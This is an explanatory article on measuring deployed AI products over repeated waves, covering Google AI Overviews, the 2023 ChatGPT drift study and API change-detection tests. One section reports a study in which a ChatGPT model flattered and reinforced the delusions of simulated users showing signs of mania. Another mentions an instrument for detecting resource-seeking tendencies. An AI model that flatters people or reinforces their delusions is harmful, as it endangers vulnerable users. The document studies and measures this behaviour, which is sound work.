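# Measuring a deployed AI system over time with fixed or rolling query samples

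## Why one measurement is not enough, and what can change between two

Repeated measurement of a deployed AI system means sending queries to an AI product that the public already uses, recording the answers, and repeating this later to see what has changed. A query is any question, search phrase or prompt. Researchers, journalists and companies measure chatbots such as ChatGPT this way, as well as AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above the search results for some queries. AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion people by Google's count, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Some studies check whether the answers are correct or which websites they cite. Others measure only the activation rate, which is the share of queries that bring up an AI answer.

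A single measurement describes the product on the day it was taken, and the product may be different a week later. In January 2026, Google removed the AI Overviews for two searches about the normal range of liver tests, after The Guardian had found misleading information in such answers. Gizmodo reported in *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) that the two searches then returned short excerpts from ordinary results. Anyone who had saved and graded the two Overviews beforehand still had a correct record of them, but users no longer saw those answers.

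### How an answer comes about

An AI Overview depends on a language model, a retrieval system that finds web pages for the model to use, rules for when to answer, and a page layout that displays the result.

The model is a version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, customized for Search. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), it works with the company's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Google's systems first retrieve pages from the search index, and the model then writes an answer based on those pages, with links to them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

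One Google search can trigger several others, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model may generate related queries, such as one about the best herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals, and fetch results for those too. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, described an AI Overview as a normal search with a few fan-out queries and a summary on top.

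Most Google searches don't produce an AI Overview. Google says it shows one when it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in the answer. It tries to keep Overviews away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may withhold them on breaking news. Xu and colleagues point out that Google does not publish the criteria or thresholds behind this policy, so outsiders can only infer them from large numbers of searches. Google also adjusts automatically which queries get Overviews. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement*, it tries them on a type of query, removes them where people don't engage, and applies the lesson to similar queries. These adjustments have no release dates that researchers could mark on a chart.

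Page layout affects what a measurement can detect. Google changes the underlying code of its results page from time to time, including the names of the elements that hold an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues therefore had their crawler (a program that runs searches and saves the pages) look for the Overview's icon and label rather than a fixed position in the code. The crawler also had to click "Show more", because the page cuts long answers short. If a crawler stops recognizing Overviews after a redesign, the measured activation rate will fall even if Overviews appear just as often as before.

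A chatbot has the same parts, but it answers nearly every query, so its rules mostly concern when to refuse and when to search the web. It also keeps track of the conversation, so the same question can get a different answer depending on what came before it. AI Mode, Google's conversational version of Search, works this way. It uses different models and techniques from AI Overviews, so Google expects the two to give different responses and links for the same query.

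Any of these parts can change without the others, or several can change at once. In November 2026, two days into a core update, a broad revision of its ranking systems, Google made a new model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode. It also began to use Hydrogen for the hardest AI Overview questions, as Southern reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (2026). Stein (2026) promised more visual responses in Google's announcement, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. The upgrade also affected retrieval. In *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, Sood (2026) writes that the upgraded Search draws on a wider range of websites and can reply with comparison tables and interactive tools where it used to give blocks of text. Four weeks earlier, Google had changed how AI Overviews show links and information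 about sources, as Budaraju announced in *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (2026).

If a researcher had run the same searches on November 9 and November 16, any difference in the results could have come from the ranking update, the new model, the wider retrieval or the new layout. The searches alone would not have shown which change was responsible.

The name on the screen does not help much either. In the same week, Google removed the model's name from the header of AI Mode, which now reads only "AI Mode" whichever model the user has selected. Google also opened another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to Pro subscribers; previously, only the more expensive Ultra plan included it. A Google vice president said the company meant to remove the label but was considering how to bring back some indicator (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*). For now, two people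 who type the same question into AI Mode may be using different models without any sign of it in the header.

### Three sources of change

Researchers call each round of data collection a wave, whether it takes a day or a month. When two waves give different results, the difference can come from the system, from the world it reports on, or from the users, who may have started asking different things.

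The sociologist Matthew Salganik drew a similar distinction for the records that online businesses accumulate about their customers. His book *Bit by Bit* (section 2.3.7, "Drifting") distinguishes changes in who uses a system (population drift), how people use it (behavioral drift), and the system itself (system drift). For somebody measuring AI answers, both kinds of drift among users appear as a change in the mix of queries. Changes in the world should be listed separately, because an AI Overview is partly made from other people's web pages.

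The web pages that Google's AI Overviews draw on change all the time. News sites publish new stories, hospitals revise their advice, and a question about the latest Oscar winner has a new correct answer every spring. Site owners also decide whether Google may use their pages. A page can appear in an AI Overview only if Google has indexed it and may show an excerpt from it. The site must also be included in Google's generative AI features through Search Console, Google's control panel for website owners. If a large publisher withdraws, the citations in AI Overviews will shift even if Google has changed nothing.

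There is less evidence of change on the users' side, because companies rarely publish what people ask. According to Search Engine Journal, Google has said that longer prompts are driving new search traffic, though no figures were given.

These sources of change also affect each other. Sood gives the example of a shopper who, since the November upgrade, can put every requirement for a laptop into one long question instead of running several searches. If shoppers do that, a change in the system has changed the queries. Users also affect the system, because Google decides where to show Overviews partly based on who engages with them.

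### The same queries or new ones

Anyone planning a second wave has to choose which queries to send. A fixed query set is a list that the researcher chooses once and sends unchanged in every wave. For a rolling sample, the researcher draws a new set of queries for each wave by the same rule, such as taking that day's trending searches.

The argument for a fixed set is old in social science. Salganik quotes the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan: "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure". Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, apply the same reasoning to Google. They object that most studies of people's exposure to AI search mix up changes in the search results with changes in what people search for. They sent the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, found AI Overviews on many more of them in 2025, and attributed the increase to Google's policies or technology.

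Repeating identical queries rules out a change in what users ask, but not a change in the web. Google shows an Overview where it has high confidence in the answer, and it tries to hold Overviews back where good pages are scarce. If better pages on a subject appear between two waves, Google could show more Overviews without changing its rule. This hardly matters for the largest change that Aral and colleagues report, the spread of Overviews from 7 countries to 229, because new web content would not switch the feature on in 222 countries. New content is harder to rule out as the cause of a rise within a single topic. Differences measured with a fixed query set can therefore reflect changes in the system or the world, but not in the mix of queries. A fixed set also lets researchers compare each query with itself, which makes small changes easier to detect.

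A fixed query sample cannot keep up with changes in how users phrase their queries. Salganik gives the example of the 2013 Occupy Gezi protests in Turkey, when people largely stopped using the protest's hashtags once everybody knew the topic, while the protests continued and even grew. A researcher who kept counting the same hashtags would have concluded that the discussion was dying down. Search phrases can fall out of use in the same way.

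Xu and colleagues instead used a rolling sample, collecting Google's trending searches every day for 40 days. They fault earlier work for relying on fixed query sets from before AI Overviews had reached their present scale. Resending the old queries would answer part of that criticism by providing current results, but it would not add new topics. A list from 2024 has no searches about the 2026 Oscars. A rolling sample includes such searches, but its results can reflect all three sources of change at once.

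### Splitting the change in an average

A short piece of arithmetic shows how the two designs relate. Let w_t(q) be query q's share of all use at time t, and let p_t(q) be the rate of the outcome for that query. For activation, p is how often an Overview appears when somebody sends the query. (It is a rate and not a plain yes or no because identical requests on the same day can differ by chance.) The average across all use is then

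P_t = Σ w_t(q) · p_t(q)

where the sum runs over all queries. Between wave 1 and wave 2 this average changes by

P_2 − P_1 = Σ w_1(q) · [p_2(q) − p_1(q)] + Σ [w_2(q) − w_1(q)] · p_2(q)

The sum with w_1 in front keeps usage as it was in wave 1 and lets only the outcomes change. A fixed query set estimates this sum if the researcher drew the queries in proportion to use at wave 1. The other sum is the composition effect, the part of the change that comes from a different mix of queries. A rolling sample drawn in proportion to current use estimates the total of the two sums. Changes in the system and changes in the world both affect p, so the formula can separate their combined effect from the effect of changes in usage, but it can't separate them from each other.

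Take a search engine with only two types of query.

| | Share of use, wave 1 | Share of use, wave 2 | Activation rate, wave 1 | Activation rate, wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Keyword searches | 80% | 60% | 10% | 10% |

In wave 1, the average activation rate is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10, or 18%. In wave 2, it is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 10, or 34%. A researcher who reuses a fixed set from wave 1 still sends a mix with 20% questions and gets 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10, or 22%. The fixed set shows 4 points of the true 16-point rise, and the missing 12 are the composition effect.

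The split depends on which wave's usage is the base. With wave 2's shares in the first sum, the same data give 8 points for changed outcomes and 8 for changed composition. The 4 points that move between the two parts arise only because questions became both more common and more likely to bring up an Overview, so no calculation can assign them to one cause. Using wave 1's shares is more practical because a researcher can send old queries to today's system but can't send today's queries to last year's system.

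The gap between the two types in this example is, if anything, modest. Xu and colleagues found that an Overview appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. Questions made up about 7.6% of their sample, and the overall rate was 13.7%. If the share of questions had doubled and both rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have risen to about 17.9% without any change at Google.

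Two query types, questions and keyword searches, are also too few for real data. In that study, the activation rate for searches that were not questions was 9.9% for single words and 38.7% for six words or more. If people begin to type longer keyword searches, the rate for keyword searches will rise even though no individual query gets a different result. A researcher who uses only these two types will mistake the rise for a change in the system.

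### Has the system changed, or what do users meet now?

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. For an average over queries, the estimand must specify whose queries the average covers and from what period. In the example, 22% and 34% are both correct activation rates for wave 2, but they answer to different estimands. Readers who see either figure in a headline will often mistake it for the other.

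A regulator who wants to know how much AI-written text the public now reads needs the 34% figure. Most of the rise from 18% to 34% came from people asking more questions, so it doesn't show that Google became almost twice as willing to show Overviews. Somebody who suspects that Google has loosened its rules should compare 18% with 22%, and also look at the two types of query separately, because the rate rose by 20 points for questions but did not change for keyword searches. Even then, changes in the web could be the cause, and to rule them out the researcher would need a record of the pages available to Google in each wave.

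## The same prompts to the same model name: ChatGPT in March and June 2023

By July 2023, many AI enthusiasts believed that GPT-4, the more capable of the two language models behind ChatGPT, had become worse since its release that spring. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, denied making it worse. That month, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June versions of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 responded to one fixed set of queries.

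Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to a model. A developer could request either a dated snapshot or a stable name such as "gpt-4", which pointed to whichever version OpenAI had made current. The Decoder reported OpenAI's announcement that the stable names would switch to the June versions on June 27. Software that relied on a stable name would then start getting different answers even though nobody had edited it. The researchers requested the snapshots by date, so they measured the effects of an announced change.

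The first version of their paper covered four tasks. Three of them produced large changes:

| Task | Queries | Score | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 500 | Correct answers | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answers | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Programming problems | 50 | Code that passed as submitted | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

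On the fourth task, 467 visual puzzles, both models improved by about 2 percentage points. OpenAI employees wrote in a July 20 blog update that most metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might have dropped, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

### Every number on the list was prime

A score of 2.4% means that the model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. Losing the ability to recognize primes would not by itself explain the fall from 97.6%, because a model that guessed at random would still get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

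*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) gave the reason within days. All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. The two Princeton researchers tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4 called almost every number prime in March and almost every number composite in June. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. Neither model usually did the arithmetic. In one March answer, GPT-4 listed all the possible factors of 19,997 and then said that none of them divided it, without doing any of the divisions.

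If a share π of the test numbers is prime, and the model is right about a share s of the primes and a share c of the composites, its accuracy is

A = π · s + (1 − π) · c

Because the list contained only primes, π is 1 and A equals s, which is how often the model answers "prime". A program that always printed "prime" would therefore have scored 100%.

In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites, which they drew at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. The bottom row of this table follows from the other two if the primes scored the same in both versions:

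| Numbers tested | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites (later version) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Implied score on the composites | 70.4% | 99.8% | 91.8% | 65.6% |

GPT-4's score still falls, but by 33 points instead of 95. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who judged all four versions equally bad. The results probably differ because their composites were harder. They left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. In a random draw from this range, about two thirds of the composites are even or end in 5, so a model could get close to GPT-4's March score of 70% on them from the last digit alone.

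A reader of AI Snake Oil (2023), the newsletter that published the critique, objected that the paper did include composite numbers, but the reader had seen only the revised version, which added them.

### Changed behavior and changed ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it may or may not display in response to a given prompt, from its behavior. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that a company does it once per model. Companies then regularly adjust the model's behavior by fine-tuning, which is cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected capabilities to stay much the same between March and June while behavior could vary a lot, and they found nothing in the study that contradicted this. The argument applies only while a company keeps updating the same pre-trained model. Google's switch to Gemini 4 Hydrogen introduced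 a new model, so capabilities could have changed too.

Varying the prompt gives more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues later added a task in which the models counted the happy numbers in a range, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. The instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6% in March, but only from 32.0% to 35.2% in June. GPT-4 did slightly better without the instruction in June than in March, but the benefit of the instruction had nearly vanished. The prime task shows the same pattern. Its prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters in March to about four in June.

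None of this proves that the June version could still have done the work under some other prompt, but it does show that the original test couldn't rule that out. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that for a developer whose prompt has stopped working, the effect can be much the same either way.

### Correct code that counted as a failure

The programming problems came from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted code against tests. The prompt asked for code only. In June, GPT-4 began putting formatting marks before and after its code, probably so that chat windows would display it neatly. LeetCode can't run code with those marks, so it rejected the answers.

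Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had never checked whether the code was correct. That is not quite right, since LeetCode does test the results. But a correct program with stray marks around it failed just like a wrong one. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for their later version, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The same answers therefore show either a 42-point fall or an 18-point rise, depending on whether formatting counts. (The rise amounts to nine problems out of 50, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become a better programmer.)

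Formatting could also produce a false improvement. The paper's later version adds a test in which a program used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions in several steps. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because in March the program couldn't read answers that didn't follow its required format, even when they were right. Another new test required the models to answer yes or no inside square brackets. GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. In June it still used the brackets but capitalized the word.

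In each of these cases, the repeated prompts detected a real change, but not the one the score was supposed to measure. A fixed query set is prone to this error when all its questions have the same correct answer, or when a single formatting habit determines whether an answer passes. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed the underlying problems as prompt sensitivity (a result may be due to the prompt rather than the model) and construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure).

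They could correct the prime result only because OpenAI still offered the March snapshot in July, so they could ask the old model new questions. Nobody can do that with last spring's AI Overviews. Anyone starting a series on such a product therefore has to include the contrasting questions in the first wave, and should keep the complete answers so that others can rescore them by a different rule.

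### What the averages left out

Some of the differences between March and June could have been due to chance, so Chen and colleagues checked this on 1,506 opinion poll questions. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. When they ran the March version twice, 2.8% of its answers differed between runs, and when they ran the June version twice, 7.0% did. Most of the 27% was therefore a real change. The 2.8% and 7.0% figures apply only to GPT-3.5 on this survey, so they don't show how stable GPT-4 was on primes or code.

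A stable average can also hide many changes. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, yet 27.9% of its answers changed. Corrected answers almost offset the new errors. Without a repeat run on the same questions within the same month, it isn't clear how many of the changes were due to chance.

### A reversal behind one name

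OpenAI also offers model names that it deliberately moves from one version to the next. One is "gpt-5-chat-latest", which its documentation describes as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two waves of conversations under that name, from mid-August and early October 2025. Both waves used the same 14 opening messages, several of them from a user with signs of mania or an interest in conspiracy theories. A second model, Kimi K2, then played the user for the rest of each 20-turn conversation. A dated snapshot of GPT-5 graded the replies for harmful behavior, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting that the user get help.

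In August, harmful behavior was about ten times as frequent and strong as helpful behavior. In October the ratio was roughly the reverse.

The August results came from an earlier benchmark called SpiralBench, so a difference in procedure could explain the reversal. That is unlikely, because ChatGPT-4o was tested in both waves and its scores stayed roughly level. The factor of ten is less certain than the direction. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found about 2.6 times as much helpful behavior as harmful. Also, only the opening messages were fixed. Kimi K2 wrote the later ones in response to the replies it received, so a small early difference may have grown over 20 turns.

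### Testing for a silent change

Twenty-turn conversations are an expensive way to find out that a model has changed. Benchmarks are not cheap either: one project that ran them on five models four times a day gave up after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, devised a test that needs only the prompt "x" and a single token of output. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

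Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. Most changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, affect nearly all of its weights, so they should slightly shift these numbers even for a meaningless prompt. But the numbers also fluctuate between identical requests, because providers process requests in batches and on different machines. The test has to separate a lasting shift from this fluctuation.

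1. Send "x" to the API N times in each of two waves, and save the log probabilities. In their experiments, the researchers used N = 10.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. For each token i, calculate its average log probability in wave 1, a_i(1), and in wave 2, a_i(2).
4. Take the average absolute difference across all n tokens: S = (1/n) · Σ |a_i(1) − a_i(2)|.
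5. Mix the 2N replies together, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
6. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the real one.

If nothing has changed, it doesn't matter which wave a reply came from, and the real S will look like the shuffled ones. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an S at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003, and an unchanged model would rarely produce such a result.

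The method was better than a test based on algebra questions at telling 290 deliberately altered copies of five open models from the originals. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. Instead of p-values, they used a stricter rule that required S to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. Of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so it is unknown how many of the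 flags were correct.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported log probabilities. In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected changes from the text output alone. They searched for prompts where a model gives two possible first words almost exactly equal probability. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the answer alternates between the two, and a tiny change in the model is enough to make one of them disappear. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

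A tester can also compare an API with a fully accessible copy of the advertised model instead of an earlier wave, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes. This can reveal a substitution that happened before anyone began to measure. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) also test whether a provider serves the model it advertises. They needed a few hundred requests to detect 10% substitution, and their test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints.

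These methods can show that something changed, but not whether the answers got better or worse. They are also hard to apply to AI Overviews. A results page shows no log probabilities, and an Overview's text can change because someone edited a web page.

### How small a change can a fixed set detect?

A fixed set of meaningful questions can show what kind of change took place if the change is large enough to notice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, worked out how large the change must be for questions about a model's tendencies, such as whether it seeks more resources than its task requires. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on harmful medical advice to change them, so the results describe the method's precision and not any provider's updates.

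Kaplan wrote 30 questions on each of two tendencies and had another model word each question six ways. Every model answered every version twice. The two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the resource questions, although nothing had changed. Kaplan calculated that the smallest change the set would detect 80% of the time was between about 3 and 11 points, depending on the model and the topic. For a set of 35 harmful requests, each in a single wording, it was 11 to 23 points.

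Adding new questions helps more than rewording existing ones, because a model tends to answer all wordings of a question alike. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions. For rare behavior, the number of replies needed becomes impractical. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each version of the model.

A model's settings can matter more than the number of questions. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. After fine-tuning on data that was three-quarters harmful, it gave the desired answer to the resource questions 1.2 points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. If a provider shortens a model's reasoning to save money, a fixed query set may therefore show a large change even though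 the weights are unchanged.

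## The same 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025

Google doesn't offer old versions of Search, so a comparison of two years is possible only if somebody saved results in both.

Aral and colleagues at MIT ran the same 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025. They kept the queries identical because most other studies, in their words, "confound changes in search results with changes in querying behavior".

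Their list has 11,372 English queries, which they round up to 12,000. They drew the queries at random from nine datasets. SerpApi, a company that runs Google searches for its customers and returns the results as data, then ran each search as if from a particular country. The researchers collected the results in three waves:

| Dates | Countries | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 to November 8, 2024 | 7 | 79,604 |
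| August 28 to September 5, 2025 | The same 7 | 79,604 |
| October 14 to November 13, 2025 | 236 others | 2,683,792 |

Together these make up the study's reported total of 2.8 million results. But only seven countries (the US, the UK, India, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and Indonesia) have results from both years. Every comparison between 2024 and 2025 therefore uses about 159,000 searches, or 6% of the total.

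### From 7 countries to 229

In the US, 42% of the queries brought up an AI Overview in 2024 and 67% did in 2025. The rate also rose in the other six countries, with relative increases ranging from 44% in the UK to 82% in Brazil.

Aral and colleagues also report that Overviews spread from 7 countries to 229. The 2025 figure is a count from their own searches in 243 countries and territories. The 14 without Overviews included France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba. In most of the others, between 55% and 70% of the queries returned an Overview, but the rate was only 8.3% in Somalia and 7.4% in Iceland.

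The 2024 figure is different because the researchers searched from only seven countries that year. They chose the countries where Overviews were publicly available when the searches began. But on October 28, midway through the first wave, Venkatachary (2024) announced in *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world* that Google was starting to bring the feature to more than 100 countries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Rolling Out To 100+ Countries & Billion+ Users* (2024) confirms that seven countries had it by default until then. Much of the spread that Aral and colleagues assign to 2025 therefore began in 2024. They also write that people in Ukraine, Russia, Israel and several other countries had never seen an Overview before 2025, but they have no 2024 searches from those countries.

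In the same announcement, Google made Overviews available in any supported language, including English, in every country that had them. Some of the English queries in Mexico, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil may have run before that change, when Overviews could have been harder to get in English there. Those four countries had the largest relative increases, but the language change probably had a modest effect, since Aral and colleagues found similar rates across all seven countries in 2024.

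Their statistical model, which predicts whether a search will bring up an Overview, has a related weakness. The country mattered more to its predictions in 2025 than in 2024, and the researchers take this as a sign of how important the geographic expansion was. But the country was bound to matter more in 2025, because the 2024 data come from seven countries with similar Overview rates, while the 2025 data include countries with no Overviews.

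### Questions, statements and names of websites

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the queries into questions, statements and navigational queries. (A navigational query is an attempt to reach a particular website, for example by typing a brand name.) Each query kept its label in both years, so a labeling mistake could not by itself create a change. The 2024 rates below follow from the increases that Aral and colleagues report:

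| Style | Queries | 2024, seven countries | 2025, seven countries | 2025, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 7,560 | 49% | 74% | 60% |
| Statements | 2,360 | 16% | 45% | 37% |
| Navigational | 1,452 | 3% | 15% | 12% |

Only the two columns for the seven countries show change over time. The researchers often give the 2025 rate for the whole world, which is easy to compare with the 2024 rate by mistake. For health queries, the rate in the original seven countries rose from 51% in 2024 to about 72% in 2025, a relative increase of 42%. The 58% reported for 2025 covers all countries. For shopping queries, the rate in the seven countries rose from 5% to about 16%, compared with 13% worldwide in 2025.

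### Other explanations for the rise

The queries were the same in both years, so a different mix of queries can't explain the change. A decision at Google could explain it, but so could other causes, such as a change in the web. For example, a search for a product might bring up an Overview in 2025 because good reviews had appeared since the previous autumn.

The researchers could check this using the ordinary search results, which they already saved. Some queries will have had nearly the same first page of results in both years. If Overviews became much more common on those queries too, new web pages are unlikely to be the cause. The check would be imperfect, since an Overview can also cite pages that aren't among the first results, as Xu and colleagues found.

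Users can also influence the results for a fixed query, because Google takes their engagement into account. If people became more used to AI answers during 2025, Google's automatic system could have shown more of them even if nobody changed a rule. Repeating the same queries does not control for such changes in what other people search for and click on.

The collection method may also have changed. According to SerpApi's *What are AI Overviews?*, the company collects only what people see without signing in to a Google account. It also adapts its software whenever Google changes the results page. Since 2025, Google has sometimes required a second request, within four minutes, to fetch the full Overview. If SerpApi missed some Overviews in 2024 that it would have caught in 2025, better collection would account for part of the rise.

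It is also unclear how far the results apply to signed-in users. In March 2025, Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* announced that users would no longer need to sign in to get Overviews. But Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews now show for signed-out users in the US* had reported in August 2024, with confirmation from Google, that Americans could already see them without an account. If a sign-in rule still applied to some countries or searches in autumn 2024, the measured rise is steeper than the one signed-in users saw.

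Even with a fixed list of searches, a composition effect can return when researchers study what the Overviews contain. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews were less varied than ordinary results and cited fewer highly credible sources. They pooled both years for this analysis, so it doesn't show whether Overviews got better or worse. Xu and colleagues later found the opposite on credibility when they compared Overviews with the whole first page.

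A fair way to find that out from the same data would be to compare only the searches that brought up an Overview in both years. With the three styles weighted by their numbers, about 37% of the searches in the seven countries brought up an Overview in 2024, and about 60% did in 2025. Many of the 2025 Overviews therefore answered queries that had none the year before. If those queries are about subjects with weaker sources, average credibility will fall even if the Overviews for the other queries are as good as before.

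### Covid and an executive order

The largest change was in Covid queries, 1% of which brought up an Overview in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues describe this as a worldwide change, but the comparison covers only seven countries. Only 74 queries mention "Covid" or "coronavirus", which makes 518 searches per year across those countries. The reported increase of 5,600% would fit 6 Overviews in 2024 and 342 in 2025. The researchers also report that only half of the Covid Overviews showed references, compared with 92% on other topics, but 2024 had too few Covid Overviews to provide a useful baseline for that figure.

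Chance can't explain such a large rise, and new web pages probably can't either. There was already plenty of material about Covid in 2024, and about half of the other health queries already brought up an Overview. Most likely, Google was withholding Overviews for Covid searches and then stopped. It does make decisions about single topics, as with the liver-test searches in January 2026.

Aral and colleagues suggest that a change in federal policy may explain why Google changed course. They note that the Biden White House pressed online platforms to act against Covid misinformation. Donald Trump reversed that policy on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, with Executive Order 14149 on "ending federal censorship". They write that people's exposure to AI answers about Covid jumped "almost overnight".

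The first wave ended on November 8, 2024, and the next began 293 days later, so the data can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. Google could have made it at any time in between, including the ten weeks before the order. Statisticians use the term interval censoring when they know that an event happened between two observations but not exactly when.

Other events happened in the same gap. In the March 2025 announcement, Google also said that it had begun using a new model, Gemini 2.0, for Overviews in the US. It would show them more often for some harder questions, starting with coding, advanced math and searches that include images. That month, Google's *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* reported that advances in its models were improving Overviews on health topics. *Year in Search* (Hordiienko, 2025), an analysis of a billion keywords by the marketing software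 company Serpstat, found that March also had the biggest jump in Overviews across all subjects. Neither Google announcement mentions Covid, so neither is a better explanation than the executive order, but the two snapshots are equally consistent with all of them.

Repeating a small share of the searches every month would have narrowed down the cause. The researchers could have sent just the 74 Covid queries from the seven countries, which takes 518 searches a month. If the rate had already jumped by early January, the order could not have been the cause. A jump in the weeks after January 20 would have made the order a serious candidate, and a jump in March would have made Google's own updates more likely. Google announced both the new model and the health update in March, so the researchers would have needed weekly or daily searches to separate their effects.

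Even a jump in late January would only have shown that the two events coincided. It would have helped to track a second group of health queries on which Google was also cautious but which were unrelated to the misinformation dispute. If Overviews became common for those queries at the same time, Google had probably relaxed its approach to health in general.

Frequent waves also reveal when a trend reverses. Semrush, another marketing software company, tracked Overviews across more than 10 million keywords during 2025. They appeared for 6.49% of keywords in January and, as Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews now show on 13% of searches* reported, for 13.14% in March. The share reached nearly 25% in July and then fell to 15.69% in November. Somebody who looked only in January and November would have reported, correctly, that the share had more than doubled, and would have missed the decline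 since the summer. (Some of the movement could come from the keywords, if Semrush changed them during the year.)

Such a decline would also affect the comparison between countries. Aral and colleagues searched from the original seven countries around the start of September 2025 and from the other 236 in October and November. The lower rates in the second group could be partly due to the later date. Repeating the list in the US during the last wave would have shown how much had changed in the meantime and added only 0.4% to the total number of searches.

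### Whose searches are these?

The paper reports that 67% "of the queries in the United States in 2025 were answered by AI". This is the share of the 11,372 queries on its list that brought up an Overview for a signed-out user in the US around the start of September, not a share of all American searches.

Aral and colleagues give the number of queries they took from each dataset:

| Dataset | Queries |
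|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google) | 3,561 |
| MS MARCO (Microsoft) | 3,386 |
| Quora Question Pairs | 3,130 |
| Google Trends keywords, 2015–2020 | 428 |
| Most-searched Google queries | 283 |
| Search4Code, coding queries (Microsoft) | 200 |
| Covid-related searches | 168 |
| Product searches, 2024 | 116 |
| Amazon shopping queries | 100 |

The first three make up 89% of the list. The researchers describe all nine datasets as containing real user searches, but Quora users write questions for other people and may word them differently from a Google search. The proportions reflect which datasets were available and how many queries the researchers took from each, rather than what any population of users searches for.

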